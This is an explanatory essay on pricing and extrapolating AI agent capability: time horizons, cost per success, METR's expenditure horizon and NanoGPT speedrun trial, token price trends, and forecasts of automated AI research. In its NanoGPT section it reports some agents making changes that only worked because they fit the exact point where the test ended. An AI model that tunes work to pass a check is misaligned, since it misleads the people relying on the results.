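Suppose a research project consists of six days of programming and four days of experiments, one after the other. Agents that program 24 times as fast would reduce the programming to six hours and the project to 4.25 days. Even if the programming took no time, the project would still take four days. A forecaster who assumed the whole project would speed up 24-fold would expect it to take 10 hours.

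Running experiments side by side can shorten the remaining time if they don't depend on each other's results. The agent in *AIRA_2* used 24 hours of graphics-processor time in its first 3 hours on the clock, which means eight processors were working at once. By then, its score almost matched the strongest rival's score after 24 hours. When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, extra processors help only if they speed up each experiment.

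## Pricing the work in money

Extra processors save time but cost money. A single figure in money can cover an agent's tokens, rented computers and the hours of the people involved. That figure can be compared directly with the wages of someone doing the same job.

### What to hold fixed

In its July 2026 note on alternative metrics, METR starts from two functions. The first, s_A(x), is the score an agent reaches for x dollars, and the second, s_H(x), is the score a human reaches for the same money. The score can be the result on one task, the chance of completing it, or the share of a benchmark passed.

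As an invented example, a company wants one of its programs to run faster. Human engineers gain 1% for every $2,500, however much the company spends. An agent finds the easy improvements quickly and then slows down:

s_H(x) = x / 2,500

s_A(x) = 0.02 · √x

| Spending | Agent's gain | Engineers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| $625 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| $1,250 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| $2,500 | 1% | 1% |
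| $10,000 | 2% | 4% |

The simplest metric is the score at a fixed cost. With $100 of spending, the agent scores 0.2%, and achieving the same score with engineers would cost $500 of their time. Most benchmark results are scores at a fixed cost, although many don't state what that cost was.

Cost at fixed score instead compares what the agent and the engineers cost to reach the same score. A 0.5% gain costs $625 with the agent and $1,250 with the engineers, so the cost ratio (the agent's cost divided by the human's) is 0.5. METR uses the inverse, the human's cost divided by the agent's. A 2% gain costs $10,000 with the agent and $5,000 with the engineers, so the cost ratio is 2. A cost ratio therefore means little without the score it was measured at.

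This metric is undefined for a score the agent can't reach at any price. That is a problem for long trends, because METR expects new models to do some things that their predecessors could hardly have done on any budget. Those tasks have no earlier price to compare against.

The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the human:

expenditure horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

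Here "sup" means the upper end of the set of budgets that meet the condition, which is $2,500 in the example. If the company must choose one, it should hire the agent on a smaller budget and the engineers on a larger one.

A company that can use both the agent and engineers should switch to engineers before its spending on the agent reaches the expenditure horizon. The first $625 spent on the agent buys a gain that would cost $1,250 from engineers, but after that, each further dollar buys more from engineers. The company can therefore save at most $625, a quarter of the expenditure horizon. METR considers this saving closer to the agent's economic value than the horizon is, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

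### The cost of one success

Many tasks are scored only as right or wrong. For these, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If an agent succeeds half the time, it needs two attempts on average, so a success costs twice as much as an attempt. An agent that never succeeds has an infinite cost per success.

For the invented shop repair, at $4 a run and 50% success, this gives $8. But Erol and colleagues applied their formula to questions with known answers. The shop's owner doesn't know whether a repair works until someone has checked it, and the check costs money whether the repair is good or bad:

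cost per success = (run cost + review cost) / success rate

If an engineer takes 15 minutes to review an attempt at $120 an hour, the review costs $30 and brings the total cost of the attempt to $34. At a success rate of 50%, the agent costs $68 per success, compared with $240 for a person who needs two hours. At a success rate of 10%, the agent costs $340 per success, so the person is cheaper.

The review accounts for $60 of the $68 cost of a success. A free model would therefore save only $8, while halving the review time would save $30. Someone who forecasts the spread of agents from token prices alone would leave out most of the cost.

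The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad repair. Suppose the reviewer misses one in ten bad repairs, and each miss costs the shop $1,000 in refunds and lost customers. At 50% success, one in eleven accepted repairs is bad. The expected cost of an accepted repair is then about $153, made up of $62 for runs and reviews and $91 for refunds and lost customers.

If the shop tries the agent once and pays a person when it fails, the expected cost is $34 plus the chance of failure times $240. This is less than the $240 cost of using a person from the start whenever the agent's success rate is above 34/240, or about 14%. An agent can therefore be worth trying on tasks much longer than its 50% horizon.

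How far beyond its horizon an agent is still worth using depends on the shape of the success curve. If run and review costs grow in proportion to human time, the threshold stays at 14%. For the earlier example of an agent with an 8-hour horizon, METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 then puts the limit at about 64 hours, while Ord's constant failure rate puts it at about 23 hours, even though the two curves agree at 8 hours.

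### Why retries often fail

Dividing by the success rate is valid only if retries are independent, meaning that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one less likely to succeed. Agents often break this assumption by failing the same tasks repeatedly, as METR found with GPT-5.

Suppose the agent always succeeds at a third of the shop's repairs, always fails at another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its first-attempt success rate is still 50%. The table gives the expected cost per repair if the shop allows the agent a fixed number of attempts and then pays a person $240 if they all fail.

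| Attempts allowed | Independent retries | A third of tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $154 | $154 |
| 2 | $111 | $151 |
| 3 | $90 | $155 |
| 4 | $79 | $163 |

With independent retries, every extra attempt saves money and the cost approaches $68. In the more realistic case, a second attempt saves $3 and a third loses money, because the agent can't do most of the repairs that remain. Using the agent is still cheaper than paying a person for every repair, but it saves about $90 per repair, compared with more than $170 when retries are independent.

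An evaluator can avoid the mistake by running the agent several times on each task and calculating each task's cost per success separately. Erol and colleagues do this, then take the cheaper of the best model and a human expert for each problem. On competition mathematics, with an expert available for problems the model couldn't solve cheaply, the average cost per problem was $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini, even though Llama-3.1-8B had the lower price per token.

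Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert almost always succeeds, which understates the cost of human work. METR's contractors often failed at long tasks. If the engineer in the example succeeded only 80% of the time and needed a $30 review, a repair would cost about $340 instead of $240.

### Is an hour of agent work getting more expensive?

If agents need ever larger budgets to reach longer horizons, they could become able to do long tasks but be too expensive to hire for them. In December 2025, Toby Ord argued that this might be happening. He used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots each model's time horizon against its budget per task. For any point on a model's curve, he divided the budget by the horizon to get the cost of replacing an hour of human work.

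At their cheapest points, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3. Beyond those points, each further gain in horizon cost more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours, the rate the chart assumes for a human engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend.

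He was cautious about the OpenAI figures because METR had estimated them from the prices of o1, an older and more expensive model. METR designs such charts to check whether a model had enough budget, not to compare prices. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which contains a similar chart in tokens, warns that comparisons of token use between models can be misleading when their scaffolds differ. Some curves on that chart jump at the end because the scaffold reminds the model to submit its work when the budget has nearly run out.

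Ord's division also inflates the hourly cost, because the budget is the most the agent may spend on any single task, while the horizon is shorter than the longest tasks it completes. An agent with a 2-hour horizon also completes some 4-hour and 8-hour tasks, and its fitted horizon would be shorter without those successes.

Suppose every success costs $2 per hour of human time. A $4 budget is enough for 2-hour tasks, but the agent's successes on longer tasks count as failures, so its measured horizon drops below two hours. Restoring the two-hour horizon requires a $16 budget, enough for an 8-hour task. Dividing $16 by two hours gives $8 an hour, four times the actual hourly cost of the work.

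A more detailed reply to Ord in 2026 found this effect in METR's data. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but the model needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. With newer prices, a method close to Ord's gave $5 to $59 an hour across the models. Those figures were 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of the successes near each model's horizon. The highest was half the engineer's hourly rate used in the chart.

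### What a 3% cost ratio leaves out

The same reply estimates that recent leading models complete tasks near their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a human would cost. This figure is the median cost ratio on tasks that each model passed and that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times that model's horizon in length. The ratio showed no upward trend from one leading model to the next.

METR's data give only the total number of tokens for each run. The reply prices them at the average of the model's input and output prices, as if half of the tokens were output. Most of an agent's tokens are input, which is cheaper, so this probably overstates the cost. However, the method gave reasonable results on a few tasks for which METR had recorded the exact cost.

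More seriously, the 3% describes only successes, and an agent may succeed mainly at the tasks that happen to be cheap. Suppose it attempts ten jobs that would each cost $960 in human time. It finishes three for $10 each and fails at the other seven after spending $100 on each. The median success costs 1% of the human price, but the company has spent $730 for three finished jobs, or about $243 each, which is 25% of the human price.

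The company can limit its costs by stopping every run at $20. It then pays $170 in total for the same three successes, or about 6% of the human price for each. The reply relies on this argument, which is a good one as long as the successes are cheap and someone can recognise them. In the reply's data, including failed runs raised the median ratios of o1-preview, o1 and o3 but hardly changed those of most other models.

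Selection also limits what can be inferred from the ratio about harder work. Among successful runs, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. Agents may be completing only the long tasks that are unusually cheap, so the fall doesn't show that they are more efficient at long tasks. The cost of completing the tasks they still fail at is unknown.

The evidence favours the reply on the trend, at least for the kind of work in METR's suite. However, the low cost ratio leaves out part of the cost of replacing a person. In the shop example, the run costs 1.7% of the human price, but the shop spends 28% of that price once it has paid for failures and reviews.

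David Rein, a METR researcher, gave a rougher estimate in a September 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. He said that METR's limit of about 8 million tokens made an agent at least ten times cheaper than an expert on the longer tasks. He expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to use more computing power.

### Bigger jobs or a bigger share of the human price

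The cost per task can rise because agents are doing larger jobs or because they are spending more on jobs of the same size. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates the two in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. If one model does 2-hour tasks for $10 each and its successor does 8-hour tasks for $40 each, the cost has quadrupled, but so has the cost of paying a human to do the task. If the successor needs $200 per task, agents have become worse value relative to human labour.

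The difference matters because the cost ratio can't keep rising for long. Spending on an agent that costs 3% of the human price could double about five times before the agent cost as much as a person. If longer horizons came from those doublings, extending them further would then cost more than hiring a person. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from agents that could do larger jobs at a similar share of human cost. He allows for exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on much more computing relative to human cost.

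A forecaster can test this by calculating the time horizon under a cost cap. The cap is a share of what a human would cost for the same task, and the horizon is the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost within the cap, given success) ≥ 0.5

Suppose an agent has an 8-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, and 90% of its successes cost less than the cap. To have a 50% chance of success within the cap, it needs at least a 56% chance without it (0.5/0.9). METR's curve falls to 56% at 6.2 hours, so the cap shortens the horizon by about a fifth.

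The reply to Ord applied this method to models since 2024, with no cap and with caps of a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of the human price. The doubling times were all between 3.0 and 3.3 months. Under the tightest cap, an agent replacing a $120-an-hour engineer may spend at most $3.75 for each hour the engineer would need. Fewer models meet the tighter caps, so the trends there are based on less data.

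A cap based on human cost allows eight times as much spending on an 8-hour task as on a 1-hour task. If the share of successes that fit under such a cap stays about the same from model to model, every horizon shrinks by the same factor and the doubling time doesn't change. AISI found that a small token budget makes progress look slower, but AISI gives every task the same number of tokens, which restricts long tasks most.

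### Falling prices and rising bills

Ord's chart shows only models that were among the best when they came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that such data don't show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper afterwards. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of that score fell by less than the token count, about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

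The most systematic estimates come from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They combined the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and estimated how the cost of running each benchmark changed among models with the same score. The table covers models that offered a higher score or a lower price than any earlier model.

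| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The last row is the most relevant to agents but by far the least certain. It rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes a price increase. The often-quoted claim that prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year is therefore well supported for answering hard questions, but not for carrying out long tasks with tools.

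The rate also depends on the level of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI adds that small, cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do especially well on benchmarks and to be more brittle on other tasks, so part of the measured fall in price may not apply to ordinary work.

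Meanwhile, the cost of running the best-scoring model on these benchmarks rose 3 to 18 times a year. Both trends are possible because the best new models use much more computing to gain their last few points. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, prices fall tenfold but the improvement takes 100 times as much computing, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

They also compared models at equal cost to see how much of the progress came from spending. Scores on GPQA-Diamond then improved only about half as fast, but holding cost constant made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Higher spending therefore explains a good deal of the progress on science questions and less of it on mathematics and software, where most time-horizon data come from.

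The falling price is the relevant one for someone with a fixed task in mind, but anyone who always wants the best available agent can expect larger bills if this pattern holds. In either case, token prices cover only part of the cost when an agent's work requires experiments.

### The NanoGPT trial

METR tested the expenditure horizon on that kind of work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The task suits this metric because progress is gradual and easy to check, and people have already put a lot of effort into it.

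METR first estimated what an improvement costs when people make it. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records took about 142 hours of work, for a combined speedup of 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then scaled those estimates up to match the contributors' figures. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% of speedup, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

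This figure could easily be too low. It leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which adds about 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records. It also leaves out the volunteers' spending on computers, but that was small. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records, and one explained that ideas were the bottleneck.

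METR then gave six models one run each, starting from record 78, with a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. The agents could use 32 graphics processors to run experiments in parallel. Chance variation in training times can make a useless change look like an improvement, so whenever an agent claimed progress, METR reran its solution at least 40 times.

The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared after these checks, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 came second, with a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. For comparison, METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

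The project's maintainer judged only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's fit for inclusion, and METR didn't subtract the rest when calculating its horizons. The agents mostly adjusted settings, and some of their changes worked only because they suited the exact point at which the test ended. But the maintainer praised GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data.

Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so free tokens would have cut those bills by only 10 to 30%. METR attributes part of the experiment cost to its own setup, since the agents had constant access to the processors and probably ran more experiments than they needed. It doesn't expect a cheaper setup to change the horizons dramatically, because the agents' curves flatten early and their best results would stay the same.

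### How firm are the dollar figures?

The horizon depends heavily on what the human work is assumed to cost. METR recalculated it for the two best models under three assumptions.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost moves Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest human cost GPT-5.5 ranks higher. The $14,400 figure also exceeds the budget for a run, so it is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have found little more with further spending. A single dollar value from this trial is therefore of limited use in a forecast. The finding that two older models achieved nothing while newer ones made real gains is more reliable.

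A company also can't multiply the gain by running the agent again. METR compares this to picking apples when the agent can reach only the lower branches. The first run takes most of the apples within reach, so a second run with the same model finds few. This is the optimisation version of the retry problem. For the same reason, the horizon is shorter when other agents have already improved the starting point. At least one of the records before number 78 was set by an AI system.

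Models that remember later records would have the opposite effect. METR discarded an earlier set of runs from record 12 because the models appeared to know some of the improvements people made after it, and Opus 4.8 could name several when asked. None of the models showed any knowledge of records after number 78.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become…* notes that METR tested only older models, not the newer Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Even stronger models have appeared since then, so these horizons are best treated as a demonstration of the method. The horizons also describe agents working alone. A researcher who uses an agent for part of the work might do better than either would alone, but METR has not measured a curve for such teams.

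### When agents win at every budget

The expenditure horizon is finite only if the human's curve eventually overtakes the agent's. If the agent does at least as well at every budget, the horizon is infinite. Two agents could both have infinite horizons even if one cost ten times as much as the other.

The metric becomes unstable before that happens. In the example at the start of this section, the agent's gain grows with the square root of its budget, so an agent that gains 10% more at every budget has a horizon 21% longer. But if the gain grew with the budget to the power of 0.9, the agent's curve would be nearly as straight as the engineers', and the same 10% improvement would multiply the horizon by 2.6. A forecaster who extrapolated the dollar figures could mistake this for a sudden acceleration in ability.

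The cost of reaching a fixed score remains a usable measure after the curves stop crossing. If an agent delivers each 1% of speedup for $500 and engineers charge $2,500 for the same gain, the cost ratio is 0.2 at every level of speedup, and it can keep falling as agents improve. METR also suggests measuring the agent's returns in dollars per 1% gain, as it did for the human contributors. Under many definitions, agents that outperform people at every budget on all AI research work would amount to automated AI research.

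## Extrapolating a trend and converting it between units

A forecaster who knows only that the time horizon doubles every few months can't work out what the longer tasks will cost or how long an agent will run. To convert the trend into another unit, the forecaster has to separate growth in the tasks from changes in how agents do them. The table shows the five readings for the invented shop repair when the task stays the same and something else changes.

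| Change | Human time | Clock time | Tokens | Tool actions | Run cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 20 minutes | 3 million | 60 | $4 |
| The model runs twice as fast | 2 hours | 12.5 minutes | 3 million | 60 | $4 |
| Prices halve | 2 hours | 20 minutes | 3 million | 60 | $2 |
| The scaffold batches calls | 2 hours | under 20 minutes | 1 million | 20 | about $1.30 |
| The model needs half the tokens | 2 hours | 12.5 minutes | 1.5 million | 60 | $2 |

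Doubling the model's speed doesn't halve the clock time, because the shop's tests take as long as before. In the last row, the model still takes 60 actions but processes half as much text in each. Human time is the same in every row, which makes it the easiest unit to convert from.

### The conversion formulas

Call a task "horizon-length" if it takes a person exactly as long as the agent's 50% horizon. By AISI's power law, the tokens for a task grow as its human time to the power a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. If the horizon grows by a factor of g in a year, next year's horizon-length task needs g^a times as many tokens as this year's, provided that agents become no more economical. If next year's model can do the same task with 1/e of the tokens, then

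token growth = g^a / e

Run cost also depends on q, the factor by which the price per token falls in a year:

cost growth = g^a / (e · q)

For clock time, the divisor is v, the factor by which models process tokens faster:

growth in the model's working time = g^a / (e · v)

The last formula leaves out tests, experiments and waits for people, so the forecaster has to add those separately.

How tokens convert to tool actions depends on the scaffold. In the shop repair, each step resends the whole history, so total tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of actions, and a tenfold increase in tokens means only about three times as many actions. If the scaffold kept the history short by summarising it, the same increase would mean about ten times as many actions.

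At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, g is about 10. If e is 1, the tokens for a horizon-length task grow fivefold in a year when a is 0.7 and tenfold when a is 1.0. If the price per token also falls fivefold, the run cost stays flat in the first case and doubles in the second, while the cost of hiring a person for the task grows tenfold.

Token savings are easy to count twice in this calculation. Most published figures on falling prices describe the price of reaching a fixed score, which already includes any saving in tokens. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, the newer model needed about a ninth of the tokens, but the price of reaching the same score fell only threefold because each token cost more. Dividing by nine for the tokens and again by three for the price would wrongly give a 27-fold fall. A price fall at a fixed score should replace the whole product e · q.

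A fivefold fall may also be too optimistic for horizon-length tasks. That figure describes the cheapest model that reaches an old score, whereas a horizon-length task requires one of the best models available. In the reply to Ord, leading models completed tasks near their horizons for about 3% of the human price, with no upward trend. If that ratio is constant, run costs have grown as fast as horizons. That would match the formula with a = 1 and no savings, so the cost would grow about tenfold a year.

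Even the fall in price for old tasks is uncertain. For software repairs, Gundlach and colleagues' 90% interval ran from a price increase to a 32-fold fall per year. Under the formula, those extremes imply that the cost of a horizon-length task could fall to about a sixth in a year or rise 14-fold.

### A worked projection

Suppose an agent has an 8-hour horizon and works at the same rates as in the shop repair. For each hour of human time, it uses 1.5 million tokens, costs $2 and takes 10 minutes of clock time, including 7.5 minutes for the model. A year later the horizon is 80 hours, and models still need the same number of tokens for a given task.

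| | 8-hour task now | 80-hour task in a year, a = 0.7 | 80-hour task in a year, a = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12 million | 60 million | 120 million |
| Run cost at the same price per token | $16 | $80 | $160 |
| Run cost if tokens are five times cheaper | $16 | $16 | $32 |
| Clock time at the same speed | 1.3 hours | 8.3 hours | 13.3 hours |
| Clock time if models are twice as fast | | 5.8 hours | 8.3 hours |

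The clock times assume that the time spent on tests and queues grows in proportion to human time, from 20 minutes to 3.3 hours. A faster model doesn't shorten that time, so doubling the model's speed shortens the longer run by only 30 to 38%.

The growth in tokens also affects the trend. A limit of 50 million tokens is ample for this agent's 8-hour tasks, but its horizon-length tasks would need more than that within 7 to 11 months. The value of g in the formula should therefore come from tests in which the token limit rose as the tasks required more tokens.

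### When better agents use fewer tokens

Measures of an agent's run, such as token counts, track how much the agent consumes, which can fall while its ability rises. The table gives the yearly growth in tokens used on a horizon-length task when the horizon grows tenfold.

| Tokens needed for the same task | a = 0.7 | a = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No change (e = 1) | 5-fold | 10-fold |
| A third as many (e = 3) | 1.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
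| A tenth as many (e = 10) | 0.5-fold | no growth |

In the bottom left case, agents can handle tasks ten times as long, but their token use on those tasks halves. A forecaster who saw only the token counts would conclude that agents had become less capable.

Inferring the time horizon from token use is therefore unreliable. Rearranging the formula gives g = (e × token growth)^(1/a). Suppose a company finds that its agents' hardest successful jobs use three times as many tokens as a year ago. If efficiency has not changed (e = 1) and a is 1.0, the horizon has tripled, a doubling time of 7.6 months. If agents now need a third as many tokens for the same task (e = 3) and a is 0.7, the horizon has grown 23-fold, a doubling time of 2.7 months. The company could narrow this range by rerunning some of last year's tasks with the new model to measure e directly.

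### How the doubling time moves the date

If the horizon doubles every D months, the time it takes to grow from h to H is

months = D · log2(H/h)

A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000, so going from one to the other takes 5.6 doublings. The dates below assume a 40-hour horizon in December 2026.

| Doubling time | Time to a 2,000-hour horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 20 months | August 2028 |
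| 4.2 months | 24 months | November 2028 |
| 7 months | 40 months | March 2030 |

Rounding the doubling time can also change the forecast date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a long-run doubling time of 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months although it is closer to 6.4. With the unrounded figure, the last row would show 36 months instead of 40.

If the starting horizon or the target is off by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time. The next table converts several problems from earlier sections into delays.

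| Reason for the delay | Doublings | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting horizon is 2.3 times too high | 1.2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| The work needs 80% success instead of 50% | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| The employer's staff are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers | 2.3 to 4.2 | 8 to 15 months | 16 to 29 months |
| Horizons in the field are 40 times shorter than in software | 5.3 | 19 months | 37 months |

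The first row uses the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, and the second assumes METR's curve with a slope of 0.6. A faster trend shortens the delays in the table, which makes a forecast less sensitive to errors of this kind. However, the last row also assumes that the other field improves as quickly as software does.

Recent horizons are also sensitive to how METR analyses its data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake, since corrected, that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. Undoing an increase of that size cuts the starting horizon by 20%, which delays the forecast date by only about five weeks if horizons double every 3.6 months. The correction also made the trend slightly less steep, because the mistake had affected earlier models less.

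The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If the trend were instead superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about 16 months instead of 20. Any number of further doublings would fit within the first 36 months. A small change in the assumed shortening can therefore change a forecast from very long horizons to unlimited ones.

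There is almost no data yet to settle the matter, since no task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes longer than 30 hours, and Fithian's results show that difficulty does not necessarily rise steadily with length. Models may also make little progress on work that software can't grade. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

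### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year is a good test of extrapolation because she explained how she made it. Extending the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised the forecast to 24 to allow for acceleration.

Her 20th and 80th percentiles, 15 and 40 hours, correspond to constant doubling times of about 7.0 and 3.8 months over the rest of the year. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 44 hours, just above her range. Her main mistake was giving too much weight to the long-run trend when recent models were improving faster.

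The starting horizon was another source of error. The top of METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 11 times the bottom, while the top of Cotra's range for the end of the year was only 2.7 times the bottom. Starting from Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and extrapolating ten months with the same 3.6-month doubling time gives a year-end horizon of 82 hours, nearly twice the result of starting one model earlier.

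In March, Cotra guessed that horizons on tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she pointed to results that depend less on a fitted curve. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in the suite would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and 4 reliably. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler, though the results were imperfect.

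Cotra's two forecasts can't be scored exactly on the task suite she made them for, because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, partly from new tasks. Their estimate supports Cotra's view that her January median was too low, but a horizon from a different set of tasks doesn't directly test that forecast. Anyone publishing such a forecast should say in advance which measurements will count if the evaluator changes the tasks.

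Cotra also doubts that the time horizon remains meaningful for work that takes weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several people, but a month-long project is easier to divide, and teams routinely divide projects that would take one person years. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others.

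She thinks this probably won't work completely, because workers benefit from understanding the whole project. Splitting a six-month project so that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. One of her METR colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need.

The choice of unit greatly affects a forecast of 2,000-hour horizons. Suppose twenty people could finish a 2,000-hour project in three 40-hour weeks, or 120 hours of team time, with some time lost to coordination. Measured in team time, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would need 1.6 doublings to reach the project's length instead of 5.6. At the fastest rate in the table, that would take about 6 months instead of 20.

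### Replacing the calendar with computing power

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend over time assume that whatever has driven progress will continue at the same pace. Others relate ability to effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for gains in training efficiency. A new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power counts as a tenfold gain in effective compute.

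In an invented example, the horizon grows in proportion to effective compute, so the 50-fold step from 40 to 2,000 hours requires 50 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the step takes 20 months. If a shortage of chips or money cuts that growth to fourfold a year, it takes 34 months. A forecast based on dates alone would not reflect the slowdown until it appeared in the measured horizons.

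A forecast based on effective compute also needs estimates of how fast effective compute will grow and how much each increase lengthens the horizon. Researchers infer effective compute partly from the models' performance, so it is not a fully independent cause of that performance.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, originally used time horizons in this way. Its model estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) treats METR's trend as the best single piece of evidence for this estimate, despite the trend's flaws.

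By August, the group was less satisfied with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree strongly about how superexponentially the horizon grows with effective compute, which leads to very different dates.

### Speed and cost in the AI Futures Project's model

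Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. Uplift reflects some practical effects that a time horizon leaves out, such as how quickly agents work and how much time engineers lose when agents fail.

An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no speed-up, so the simple version of the method assumes exponential growth in the uplift minus 1. If u is the uplift today and U is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder,

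months = D · log2((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The group's full model gives a median required uplift of 32. Lifland and colleagues expect the true figure to be somewhat lower because the model leaves out the possibility that AI does coding tasks less efficiently than people. A company could presumably replace its engineers with agents that are slow or expensive at some tasks, and the overall speed-up at that point would then be smaller. In the simple formula, reducing the requirement from 32 to 20 brings the date forward by about three and a half months. This is a manual correction to one number and doesn't separate the agents' speed from their cost.

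The estimate of today's uplift matters more. A METR study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR considers this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal Anthropic survey from April gave an average of 4, which may be too high because employees overestimate the benefit. With Kokotajlo's other estimates, an uplift of 1.2 gives 33 months and an uplift of 4 gives 13.

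Forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates in August, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging, but they had to revise the forecasts within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

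They kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, rather than rebuilding the model. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This is the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. The full model's date is earlier partly because it lets automation speed up further progress, which most of the simpler methods don't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher has also published a simplified version of the model.

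If AI keeps speeding up AI research, a constant doubling time will give dates that are too late. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The 3.6-month doubling time may already include part of the speed-up, because METR estimated it from recent models, some of which developers probably built with AI's help. It would therefore be wrong to divide it by 1.7.

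### Does "exponential" depend on the axis?

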